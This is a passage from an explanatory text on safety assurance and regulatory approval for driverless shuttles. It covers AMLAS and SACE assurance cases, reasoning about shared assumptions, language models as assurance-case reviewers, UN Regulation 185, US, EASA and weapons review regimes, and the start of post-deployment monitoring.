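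| AMLAS stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
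| 4. Learning | The measurable requirements; development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design choices and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the system around it | Results from testing the two together |

At the first stage, the requirement might be for the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. A neural network cannot learn from that sentence, so at the second stage engineers turn it into measures, such as placing a person within five pixels of her true position in the image. They also state what must not affect the result, such as her pose or the lighting. A general accuracy score is not enough because some errors are much more dangerous than others, as when a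 detector reads a 40 mph sign as 70 rather than 30.

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes impossible in practice. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, complete data would have to cover 16,856 combinations. The developers have to find the gaps in the data and explain why those gaps are tolerable.

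A separate team gathers the verification data and uses it to try to make the model fail. The developers must not see this data, because they could then train the model to pass those examples without fixing the weakness the examples revealed.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the process results in 34 pieces of evidence. Even with that much evidence for one part of one vehicle, the top claim of an AMLAS case is only that the component meets the safety requirements it was given. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that those requirements are correct. If they specify detecting pedestrians at 50 metres but the shuttle needs 70, it could still hit someone even if every stage went perfectly. The case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

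### A case for the whole system

For that larger case, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. Stages 4 to 6 repeat at each level of the design, from the whole shuttle down to individual cameras.

| SACE stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The concept of the system | Its autonomous capabilities; a model of its operating domain; the scenarios it will meet |
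| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The domain model and scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions; a checked list of hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The results of stages 1 and 2; a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safety requirements for the whole system; tighter operating limits for when something fails |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above; the design at this level | Requirements for this level, with a justification |
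| 5. Design | Requirements for this level; the design process | The design, a log of decisions, a justification and an independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The design and the domain model | A safety analysis; design changes or extra requirements |
| 7. Operation outside the domain | The domain model; conditions outside it; the risks that those affected will accept | Tests of whether the system recognises the boundary; a strategy for keeping risk low beyond it |
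| 8. Verification | The operating context and all the safety requirements | A verification strategy, plan, log and results |

At the second stage, analysts compare the actual surroundings with the system's internal model of them, for each action the system could take. Suppose a shuttle reaches a roundabout. If a cyclist is coming but the shuttle's model shows a clear way, the shuttle could enter and kill her. If nobody is coming but the model shows a cyclist, the shuttle could stop without warning and the car behind could hit it. The analysts then record each hazard as a scenario, which consists of a state of the surroundings and a decision. They leave out the error in the model because it is only one possible cause of the hazard.

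The seventh stage deals with conditions that the designers excluded. The shuttles are not allowed to run in snow, but winter rain can turn to sleet and then to snow during a journey. The shuttle has to detect the change with the sensors it has, without switching back and forth every few seconds, and then respond sensibly, for example by pulling in.

Researchers have begun to build tools around these stages. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes using rare, difficult scenarios to find hazards at stage 2, test boundaries at stage 7 and verify behaviour at stage 8. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports in *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* that companies, regulators and government use and recommend both AMLAS and SACE. York developed both methods, and their popularity is not evidence that they prevent accidents.

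### Where responsibility and ethics come in

SACE leaves law and ethics to other guidance and uses the results as its definition of "sufficiently safe", which someone still has to defend. Hawkins and colleagues point out that passengers and other road users bear the risk from an autonomous car, while the engineers who build it judge whether that risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues want the engineers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement.

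In 2023, Porter and other colleagues at York published an ethics assurance pattern that covers this wider judgement, using a robotaxi service as the worked example. Lee and colleagues say the pattern turns ethical principles into top-level claims. The principles are benefit, avoidance of harm, respect for human autonomy, justice, and transparency, which supports the other four.

For the shuttles, the claim about benefit might be that people without cars can get to the hospital in the evening. The claim about harm is that the remaining risk of injury is tolerable, which the safety case supports. Autonomy here means people's control over their own lives. A passenger can choose another way to travel, but a pedestrian can't opt out of meeting a shuttle. The claim about justice covers how benefits and risks are shared. If commuters get most of the benefit while blind pedestrians bear most of the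 risk, the service may be unjust even if its total benefit outweighs its total risk. Transparency helps because people need the facts behind these claims to challenge them.

The company has to argue that each person on its responsibility diagram can do what their role requires. If a supervisor would take the blame for faults she could not see, that counts as a burden on her, and the company must justify or remove it.

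The pattern does not provide a way to weigh a hospital visit against a broken wrist. A tidy diagram could even make a disputed value judgement look like an engineering result. The pattern's advantage is that an opponent can point to the exact claim she rejects.

### A partial case for the shuttles

The company's top claim is that the shuttle service is acceptable for carrying the public within its operating domain. It argues that this holds if the service meets all three of its aims, and gives each aim a branch:

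| Branch | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The fleet meets Stops and Injuries. | Simulated encounters with pedestrians; track tests; the calculation of how long requests wait |
| Calibrated trust | The people concerned meet Supervisors and Pedestrians. | The supervisors' drill; simulated shifts with hidden unsafe proposals; the street mock-up |
| Legal accountability | The company meets Approval and Answers. | The log of named approvals; the checked rule for dead traffic lights; timed requests for journey data |

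The case is unfinished. For example, the company puts a hollow diamond under Injuries to mark that part as incomplete, because the fleet has not driven the 3.0 million crash-free miles that the simple formula requires.

All three branches also depend on the assumption that a supervisor decides within 30 seconds of picking up a request. That figure came from the drill, where a trainer told each supervisor which street the shuttle was on before the scene began, something nobody does on an ordinary shift.

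Hawkins and colleagues give a reason to be suspicious of such figures. A person taking over from a machine needs time to understand the situation and act safely, which can be much longer than her reaction time. They cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering. The supervisors don't steer, so that number doesn't apply to them, but they also need time to understand the situation before they can act safely. When the company times them during simulated shifts, they typically take 50 seconds, and spend the first 20 working out where the shuttle is.

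In the reliability branch, responding to a request takes 80 seconds (10 to pick it up, 50 to decide and 20 to get the shuttle moving), which exceeds the 60-second limit. The fleet makes about 100,000 requests a year. If one in 500 comes from a shuttle standing in a traffic lane, these delays cause about 200 breaches, which is the whole year's allowance.

Supervisors could hurry to finish within 30 seconds, but this would weaken the trust branch of the argument. They would have only ten seconds to judge the manoeuvre, compared with 30 in the drill, so their drill scores would be poor evidence of how often they approve unsafe manoeuvres.

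The damage to legal accountability is easier to miss. At dead traffic lights, a shuttle may cross a clear junction if no supervisor answers within 45 seconds, under the standing approval of the head of operations. The company meant this rule for power cuts, when requests to supervisors queue up. With decisions taking 50 seconds, the timer runs out first even when a supervisor is already looking at the junction and may be about to refuse because she has seen an ambulance. The log would still contain a name, as Approval requires, but it would be that of the head of operations, who had not seen the junction.

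The company will change the console to show a map and the last 20 seconds of video with each request, and will stop the timer when a supervisor picks the request up. Stopping the timer lets the supervisor make the decision again but may keep the shuttle waiting longer, so Stops now depends on whether the new display saves enough time. The manufacturer also has to check and sign the altered rule. Until the company has new timings, it marks all three branches as open to challenge.

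It records the defeater as *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends, with the component affected (the console) and the conditions in which the problem arises (ordinary shifts). Recording both makes it harder to report only the convenient doubts, and shows which components nobody has examined.

### Why confidence in the branches cannot be multiplied

Before it found the mistake, the company might have tried to calculate its confidence in the whole case. Suppose it was 92 per cent confident in the 30-second assumption. If the assumption was true, each branch had a 98 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. If it was false, all three failed. Its confidence in each branch was then 0.92 × 0.98, or about 90 per cent.

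The correct figure for the whole case is 0.92 × 0.98³, or 87 per cent. Multiplying the 90 per cent figures for the three branches gives 73 per cent, which is too low because the branches are not independent.

| | Treating the branches as independent | Allowing for the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All three branches hold | 73% | 87% |
| All three branches fail | 0.1% | 8% |
| Confidence in a second branch after one has failed | 90% | 18% |

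Multiplying the branches' probabilities makes the company underestimate the chance of complete success and greatly underestimate the chance of complete failure. It also hides the most useful warning, that a failure in one branch should remove most of the company's confidence in the others.

The same error is more dangerous when several pieces of evidence support one claim. If three tests each leave a 10 per cent doubt, the doubts can be multiplied to give 0.1 per cent only if they are independent. If all three tests used the same briefed supervisors, the doubt could still be close to 10 per cent. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hardware, where identical backup components share the same limitations, so the same inputs can make them fail together.

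Even the corrected figure of 87 per cent depends on guesses. The company would learn more by spending an afternoon timing its supervisors.

### Cases written to persuade

A company usually writes an assurance case to get permission to do something, a motive that makes it less likely to find faults. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod fire describes the best-known example of what can go wrong. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have revealed the danger that destroyed it. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The contractor left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename such documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

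*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with weak guidance on building arguments and poor handling of uncertainty. Confirmation bias can affect honest people too. The shuttle company's engineers wanted a response time, found one in the drill, and had no reason to look for a worse one.

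Machine learning makes the uncertainty harder to deal with. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) concludes that assurance for systems that use it still falls short of assurance for conventional systems, and claims only that a combination of new methods "may go some way" to closing the gaps.

There is also little evidence that assurance cases make anything safer. A fair comparison would be difficult because industries that demand them, such as nuclear power, tend to have strict inspectors as well, so a good safety record could be due to the inspectors. Another, related criticism on the 2018 list is that the value of a case depends on the regulatory culture around it.

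Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby address confirmation bias with Assurance 2.0, a method that makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. The people writing the case look for reasons why each step might be wrong, record them, and either resolve them or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. They also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. The drill timings fail this test because briefed supervisors would have taken 30 seconds in the drill whether or not they were slower on the road. The timings therefore barely supported the claim.

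Asking that question would have revealed the company's mistake. But people facing a launch date can tick off a list of doubts as mechanically as a list of hazards, so independent review is a necessary second defence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a high-risk design may need to come from a different organisation.

The GSN standard divides the review into four steps. The reviewer first traces how each claim connects to its evidence, then looks for structural errors such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. Next, she checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous. Finally, she attacks the argument and looks for defeaters. This step is the hardest and requires the most knowledge of the system.

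According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and many may spend so much effort finding the argument that they comment on its presentation rather than its substance.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving system. Each model reviewed each case against each of the four steps, five times with each of three kinds of instruction, for a total of 960 reviews.

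A researcher then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 overall when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example. It averaged 2.92 with only a basic description of the task.

DeepSeek-R1's best reviews were informative (average score 1.2) and coherent (1.9) but only moderately useful (2.7), a weakness the overall average doesn't show. All four models also sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. In the infusion pump case, two different claims had the same label and only one lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did.

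The models disagreed about how good the cases were. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These scores overstate the disagreement, because the measure treats ratings of 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement, and most of the average ratings were close to 3. Still, a second model's approval would give a company little confirmation.

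Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not measure what share of the real faults the models found or calculate a rate of false alarms. Two researchers agreed on the scoring guidelines, but one of them, a co-author, scored all 960 reviews alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. Much stronger models are now available and may well do better, but the same scoring method would not show whether they find the important faults.

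The shuttle company can find out at little cost by planting 20 known faults in a copy of its case. One of these should be the original 30-second assumption, with the trainer's briefing mentioned in an appendix. The company then counts how many of the faults a current model finds and how many it reports that aren't real, and compares these results with a human reviewer's on the same copy.

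## Obtaining approval from a regulator

The shuttle company and the manufacturer wrote the safety case and both want it accepted, so a regulator with no stake in the launch has to review it and be able to refuse approval. Bus companies face the same scrutiny, but a driverless shuttle doesn't fit the categories regulators use for buses.

### Four things to certify

Regulators can certify a product, an organisation's processes, a person's competence or a particular use. On an ordinary bus service, different bodies can handle these separately:

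| What the regulator certifies | Ordinary bus service | Complication with a driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The model of bus | The product now includes the driving, and an update can change it overnight. |
| An organisation's processes | How the bus company manages safety and maintenance | The manufacturer's way of writing and testing software affects how every vehicle drives. |
| A person's competence | The driver | The supervisor's competence depends on her console and on how many shuttles are waiting. |
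| A particular use | The route | The shuttle can drive only in its operating domain, so nobody can judge the product apart from its use. |

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants regulators to evaluate an automated driving system as a driver. Taken literally, that would mean a driving test, but a regulator also has to examine how the manufacturer found and removed faults that a test could miss. Britain's test lasts about 40 minutes, which is enough for a person because someone who can handle one roundabout can usually handle the next. Software may handle a thousand roundabouts and still fail at one where the sun is low.

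In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that vehicle regulators check a company's "AI management system", meaning how it handles data, models and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, this would avoid both AI tests for individual products and re-approval of updated models. It would save a great deal of work, but a well-run company can still release a bad update.

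### The same requirements under two treaties

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), now No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share a technical basis but have different legal effects. The Regulation comes under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU and Japan. Most members use *type approval*, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals. The GTR serves as a template for national rules and comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

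The GTR entered the UN's register with the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, notes that a country can decline to adopt the GTR if it gives its reasons. China is preparing a national regulation based on the GTR, with more detailed provisions.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the Regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the treaty sets a longer period for this Regulation. The guidance document on how to apply it may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs'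 *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

The Regulation covers systems that perform the whole driving task within an operating domain, in cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. It distinguishes features that can hand over to a person in the vehicle from those, like the shuttles', that cannot rely on anyone to take over. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE, states that in both cases the vehicle must aim to stop in a safe, legal place after it leaves its domain.

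### From the audit to the decision

#### Auditing the safety management system

The authority first audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the processes the manufacturer uses to find, control and monitor risk over a product's life. Under the proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the assessor checks that the written safety policy sets out principles, governance and ways of involving staff, and includes evidence of commitment.

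Since any company can write a good policy, an assessor could find out whether the shuttle manufacturer follows its own by tracing one fault, such as the late video, through the records. She would check who reported it, who judged how serious it was, and whether the correction reached all 40 shuttles.

One proposed edit to the guidance would make the audit easier to pass. The earlier wording referred to "effective" communication channels and to competence that a company actively develops. The new wording refers only to the existence of channels and training plans, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with a safety hotline that people are too afraid to call.

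#### Checking the simulation

The assessor next decides how far to trust the manufacturer's test environments. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft GTR, explains that authorities must be able to rely on simulation results and understand their limitations.

Suppose the simulator predicts that a shuttle travelling at 20 mph will stop within 13 metres. The manufacturer repeats the manoeuvre on a dry tarmac track and measures the distance. If the measurement agrees with the prediction, the assessor can accept simulated braking on dry tarmac, but the test gives her no evidence about braking on wet cobbles. She also needs to know which version of the simulator produced each result, because an old result may reflect a fault that the manufacturer has since corrected.

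The January 2026 draft of the GTR even called for the qualifications of individual simulation staff. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry association, objected that assessors should judge the output, not the employees. The objection is reasonable because comparing the output with track measurements provides much better evidence than staff qualifications do. Qualifications matter more when there are no such measurements.

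#### Track and road tests

The manufacturer must also test on a track and on real roads. The authority may run its own confirmatory tests. Under the draft GTR, each country can choose whether its authority runs them.

Confirmatory tests cannot establish a low crash rate. In the manufacturer's simulation, a shuttle hits 0.2 per cent of the pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. If an authority staged 50 such encounters with dummies, it would see no collisions about 90 per cent of the time (0.998 to the power of 50). It would probably see none even if the true rate were five times as high. The tests are more useful for checking the simulation's predictions. If the manufacturer predicts a stopping distance of 13 metres and the authority measures 16 metres on three runs, the authority has good reason to doubt thousands of simulated results.

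#### Assessing the safety case

The safety case comes next. The draft GTR required it to include a description of the system, an explanation of how its design keeps it safe, and a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that it left open whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer, what qualifications the reviewer needed, and who would be responsible if the reviewer approved a flawed one.

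The assessor then has to match the case to the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UK found some requirements in No. 185 with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The UK has asked whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it.

#### Granting or refusing approval

Finally, the authority grants or refuses approval. Other countries that apply the Regulation accept an approval without repeating the work. Switzerland asked whether the skills that the Regulation requires of authorities are also required in countries that accept an approval. The UK's representative replied that the requirement applies only to the country that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The other countries therefore rely on the granting authority's competence.

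The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several vehicle makers without a full assessment each time. But the supplier might withhold information that a vehicle maker needs, and it would be less clear which company was legally responsible. For the shuttles, a single approval held by the manufacturer is simpler.

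### Judging "unreasonable risk" without a pass mark

The manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, defines this as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards, which engineers cannot measure. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, stress that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to have the same expectations.

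According to the Department for Transport, No. 185 requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which gives the assessor a benchmark similar to Britain's draft standard. Under the proposed guidance, it is up to the manufacturer to explain how it applies this requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists two broad approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour, and does not treat either as better.

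The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The manufacturer compares the shuttle with an imaginary driver who needs one second to react and then brakes hard. The shuttle reacts in 0.3 seconds but brakes more gently, to protect standing passengers. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate, the stopping distance is:

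d = vt + v²/(2b)

| | Speed | Reaction time | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who only reacts | 20 mph | 1 second | 7 m/s² | 15 metres |
| Shuttle | 20 mph | 0.3 seconds | 4 m/s² | 13 metres |
| Driver who slows down beforehand | 12 mph | 1 second | 7 m/s² | 7 metres |

The shuttle performs better than the first driver but much worse than the second, who noticed feet under the van and slowed down, as a careful driver often would. The assessor should therefore ask the manufacturer why it chose a driver who doesn't anticipate anything for comparison, and whether the shuttle can slow down in response to the same clues.

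The regulator also has to decide whether the manufacturer has considered enough situations. The case must cover those that are "reasonably foreseeable", which has no obvious limit. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts wondered whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but someone still has to distinguish animals that matter, such as a dog on the crossing, from those that don't, such as a wasp.

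Some of the foreseeable dangers of a slow automated shuttle have nothing to do with driving. A report on low-speed automated vehicles by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) lists harm from doors, electric shock and fire, as well as medical emergencies and assaults on board. A bus driver would deal with the last two, so the shuttle company needs to show who will handle them when there is no driver.

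A numerical target would not remove the need for judgement. The European Union's type-approval law for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, also requires freedom from unreasonable risk. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may justify others. At an average of 10 mph, the 40 shuttles run for 200,000 hours a year, so this criterion would allow them one death in 50 years. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 150 years of operation without a death, so the assessor would still have to judge simulations and arguments.

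### Whether assessors have too much discretion

The UN rules deliberately rely more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests, with good reason. A motorway lorry and a town shuttle face different dangers, so a test that is demanding for one may be irrelevant to the other. Developers could also tune their software to a published list of tests, which would not cover everything pedestrians do.

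Flexible rules also leave room for new designs. In *end-to-end* driving, one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing what the vehicle does. A rule requiring a separate test of the pedestrian-detection component might make no sense for such a system. But it is hard to write a convincing safety case for such a system. Japan has warned that the model's decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and wants the UN group to consider specific requirements.

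#### Different decisions on the same evidence

In the shuttle case, one competent assessor could accept the driver who only reacts, while another could insist on the driver who slows down. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer has an incentive to apply in the country where it expects the most lenient assessor.

Guidance should narrow the differences, but Europe's experience suggests that it takes time to produce. The European Commission (2025) began interpreting its own law in 2022 and published a first document in early 2024. It added material on safety management and remote management in early 2025, and later added guidance on the authorities' own tests.

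The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also complains that nobody can measure equivalence to a careful driver. It prefers a standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure. Consumer Reports shares the complaint about the careful driver but wants the regulator to set objective criteria. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, similarly argued that under the draft EU law regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. This is right in principle, because the manufacturer should not choose how much risk pedestrians bear. A regulator could at least publish the reference drivers it will accept.

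#### Evidence from the applicant

Most of the evidence comes from the company seeking approval. The company owns the simulator and the test logs, and it knows which results it left out. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation.

The UN process provides for review, but the quality of the review depends on the reviewers. The Alliance claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR calls for. It has an interest in saying so, since it opposes approval before deployment in the United States. Still, an authority with a few specialists can't recheck everything a large developer produces.

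The assessor could select 200 of the manufacturer's 100,000 simulated encounters at random, ask for the raw files and have an outside laboratory rerun them. If the manufacturer had wrongly recorded 2 per cent of the results, there would be a 98 per cent chance that the sample contained at least one mistake. The check would expose careless or selective reporting, but not a fault in the simulator that affects every run.

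A few fixed tests would also help. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 79 per cent supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Public support doesn't make a test a good one, but this test would set a minimum standard that developers had to meet, whatever they argued in the safety case. The safety case would cover everything else.

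The Alliance also warns that an honest record of doubts could become evidence against the company that wrote it, because American courts give people who sue a company wide access to its documents. If manufacturers therefore record fewer doubts, their cases will look tidier but give assessors less information. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses, which could encourage candour but could also hide a known danger from someone the vehicle has injured.

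### Cars in America, aircraft in Europe and weapons

#### The manufacturer's own certificate

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the vehicle first. NHTSA can investigate and act against defects afterwards. By law the standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies.

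This works well for brakes, because anyone with a track and a tape measure can repeat the test. But as of May 2026, no federal safety standard covered automated driving itself. A shuttle with ordinary controls could meet every federal standard even if its software drove badly, though a state might refuse to let it operate. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and will take comments until July 2027.

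Waymo built its good safety record under this system, so prior federal approval is not essential to safe driving. But the system depends heavily on the company being careful, and NHTSA might not notice a careless manufacturer until its vehicles had hurt someone.

The GTR's safety case does not fit easily here because it is a document, not a measurable property of a vehicle. The Alliance suggests putting it in a separate regulation on documents and audits that would not require approval before deployment. NHTSA could then demand a safety case and use it in an investigation, but the shuttles would already be on the road.

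#### AI in aviation

European aviation regulators already certify aircraft, the organisations that design and operate them, and pilots. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which is not binding. EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

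EASA's proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Applicants would have to justify their training data and learning process, show that users can understand the system and work with it, and assess ethical questions. EASA left out more advanced automation, so an aircraft that flies without human supervision would fall outside the proposal. Software that helps a human supervisor rank requests would be closer to what EASA intended to cover.

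#### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which replaced the 2012 original, requires this review before formal development and again before use in the field. Three officials must approve each time, including the department's head of policy and the second-highest military officer.

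The officials consider whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also need evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, that it will operate only within the area and time its commander intended, and that operators can understand its controls. A separate legal review examines whether the weapon complies with the law of war.

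The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "unreasonable". The reviewers also work for the department that wants the weapon, whereas a type-approval authority does not sell the cars it approves. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack. The advantage of the senior review is that named people with real authority have to agree before the department spends heavily on development.

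#### What each regime examines

| Regime | Reliability | Human trust | Legal accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An authority examines processes, tests and the safety case before sale. | Covers safe interaction with users and foreseeable misuse, but has no pass mark for calibrated trust. | Identifies the manufacturer; national law settles penalties and compensation. |
| US self-certification | Objective standards for parts such as brakes, but none for automated driving. | No federal test of trust in automated driving. | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle and must deal with defects. |
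| EASA's proposal | Evidence about the data, the learning process and the finished system. | Requires evidence about how people understand and work with the AI. | Relies mainly on organisations and people who already hold aviation approvals. |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, including against an adaptive enemy. | Training, clear controls and a test of human judgement. | Names the approving officials and holds users to the law of war; does not settle compensation. |

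All four focus most on reliability and least on people outside the machine. A pedestrian may want to know whether a vehicle is driving itself. Japan has proposed rules for a lamp that would show this, and reported that about 70 per cent of people surveyed in four countries wanted automated driving to be visible from outside. The pedestrian would know from the lamp that no human was driving, but not whether the vehicle had detected her. The shuttle company's trial is more informative than a survey because it tests what volunteers actually do.

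### The submission for the shuttles

The manufacturer prepares an application to Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency for the period after No. 185 takes effect. Britain's self-driving test and the operator's licence are separate requirements. The application contains the manufacturer's safety management records, a comparison of its simulator with track measurements, its road test results and the safety case. Because the shuttles often depend on a supervisor, the shuttle company adds its drill results, staff rota and response times.

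It also adds a plan for passengers who fall ill or feel threatened. A button connects them to a supervisor, who can stop the shuttle and call an ambulance or the police. These calls could take her far longer than the usual two minutes, so the company includes them in its staffing calculation and keeps a fifth person on call.

The agency could still refuse, most probably for one of two reasons.

The case relies on response times nobody has measured. Supervisors using the old console took 50 seconds to decide instead of the required 30, and the company has not timed anyone on the new one. The draft GTR treated unreasonable disruption to traffic as a performance issue, so the assessor can't dismiss a blocked lane as an inconvenience. She would also ask what happens if a supervisor doesn't respond. The UK has suggested that future UN requirements may need to cover this situation, and the manufacturer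 has not yet signed the shuttles' own rule for dead traffic lights.

The company can fill the first gap quickly. It times supervisors on simulated shifts, without telling them where each shuttle is. If they were too slow on one request in 20, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of answering 59 in a row on time (0.95 to the power of 59). At 20 requests an hour, 59 requests take about three hours. About 200 requests a year come from shuttles standing in a traffic lane, so a failure rate of one in 20 would cause roughly ten breaches of the Stops requirement, well within the 200 allowed. The company repeats the test at night and with market-day traffic, because supervisors who answer on time on a quiet morning might not do so in those conditions.

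The other likely reason is the simulator. The manufacturer compared it with track tests on dry tarmac, but the market square has cobbles and it often rains. When the agency tests a shuttle on wet cobbles at 20 mph, the shuttle stops in 16 metres instead of the predicted 13. A human driver would also need more distance there, so the shuttle may still be safe enough. But the manufacturer's estimate of one pedestrian collision per 10 million miles came from a simulator that overestimates tyre grip on some of the town's busiest streets.

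Slowing to 17 mph would recover the lost distance, since at that speed the shuttle stops in about 12 metres on wet cobbles. The manufacturer marks the cobbled streets on the shuttle's map, uses a rain sensor to trigger the lower speed limit, and tests what happens when the sensor fails. It then corrects the tyre model and reruns the 100,000 encounters before it applies for approval again.

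## Keeping approval valid after deployment

If the Vehicle Certification Agency accepts the second application, it will have approved one version of the software for a town with a particular layout and traffic, based partly on tests with a particular group of supervisors. The software, layout, traffic and supervisors will probably all have changed within a year.

### Why approval goes out of date

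Software changes fastest, and one overnight update can put the old test results in doubt. The town changes too. The council may turn a traffic lane into a cycle track, and pedestrians may grow careless around the shuttles.

A supervisor can become too trusting or too cautious over time. After a year of sensible proposals, she may start approving new ones without reviewing them. A widely reported near miss could instead make her refuse anything that involves a cyclist.

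In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues pointed out that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will never change. Regulators can partly make up for this with *change control*, which requires fresh approval before certain changes. According to California's utilities and passenger transport regulator (CPUC, 2026), a manufacturer that wants to run driverless cars in a new area of the state must amend its application and wait for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve it. This works for changes that a company chooses to make, but complacency can develop without anyone choosing it, so a company also has to monitor what happens on the road.

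### The monitoring cycle

The shuttle company and the manufacturer agree on a cycle before launch:

1. Choose indicators that would reveal whether a claim in the assurance case has stopped being true.
2. Set a threshold for each indicator, low enough to give early warning but high enough that chance rarely triggers it.
3. Collect the data and compare it with the thresholds.
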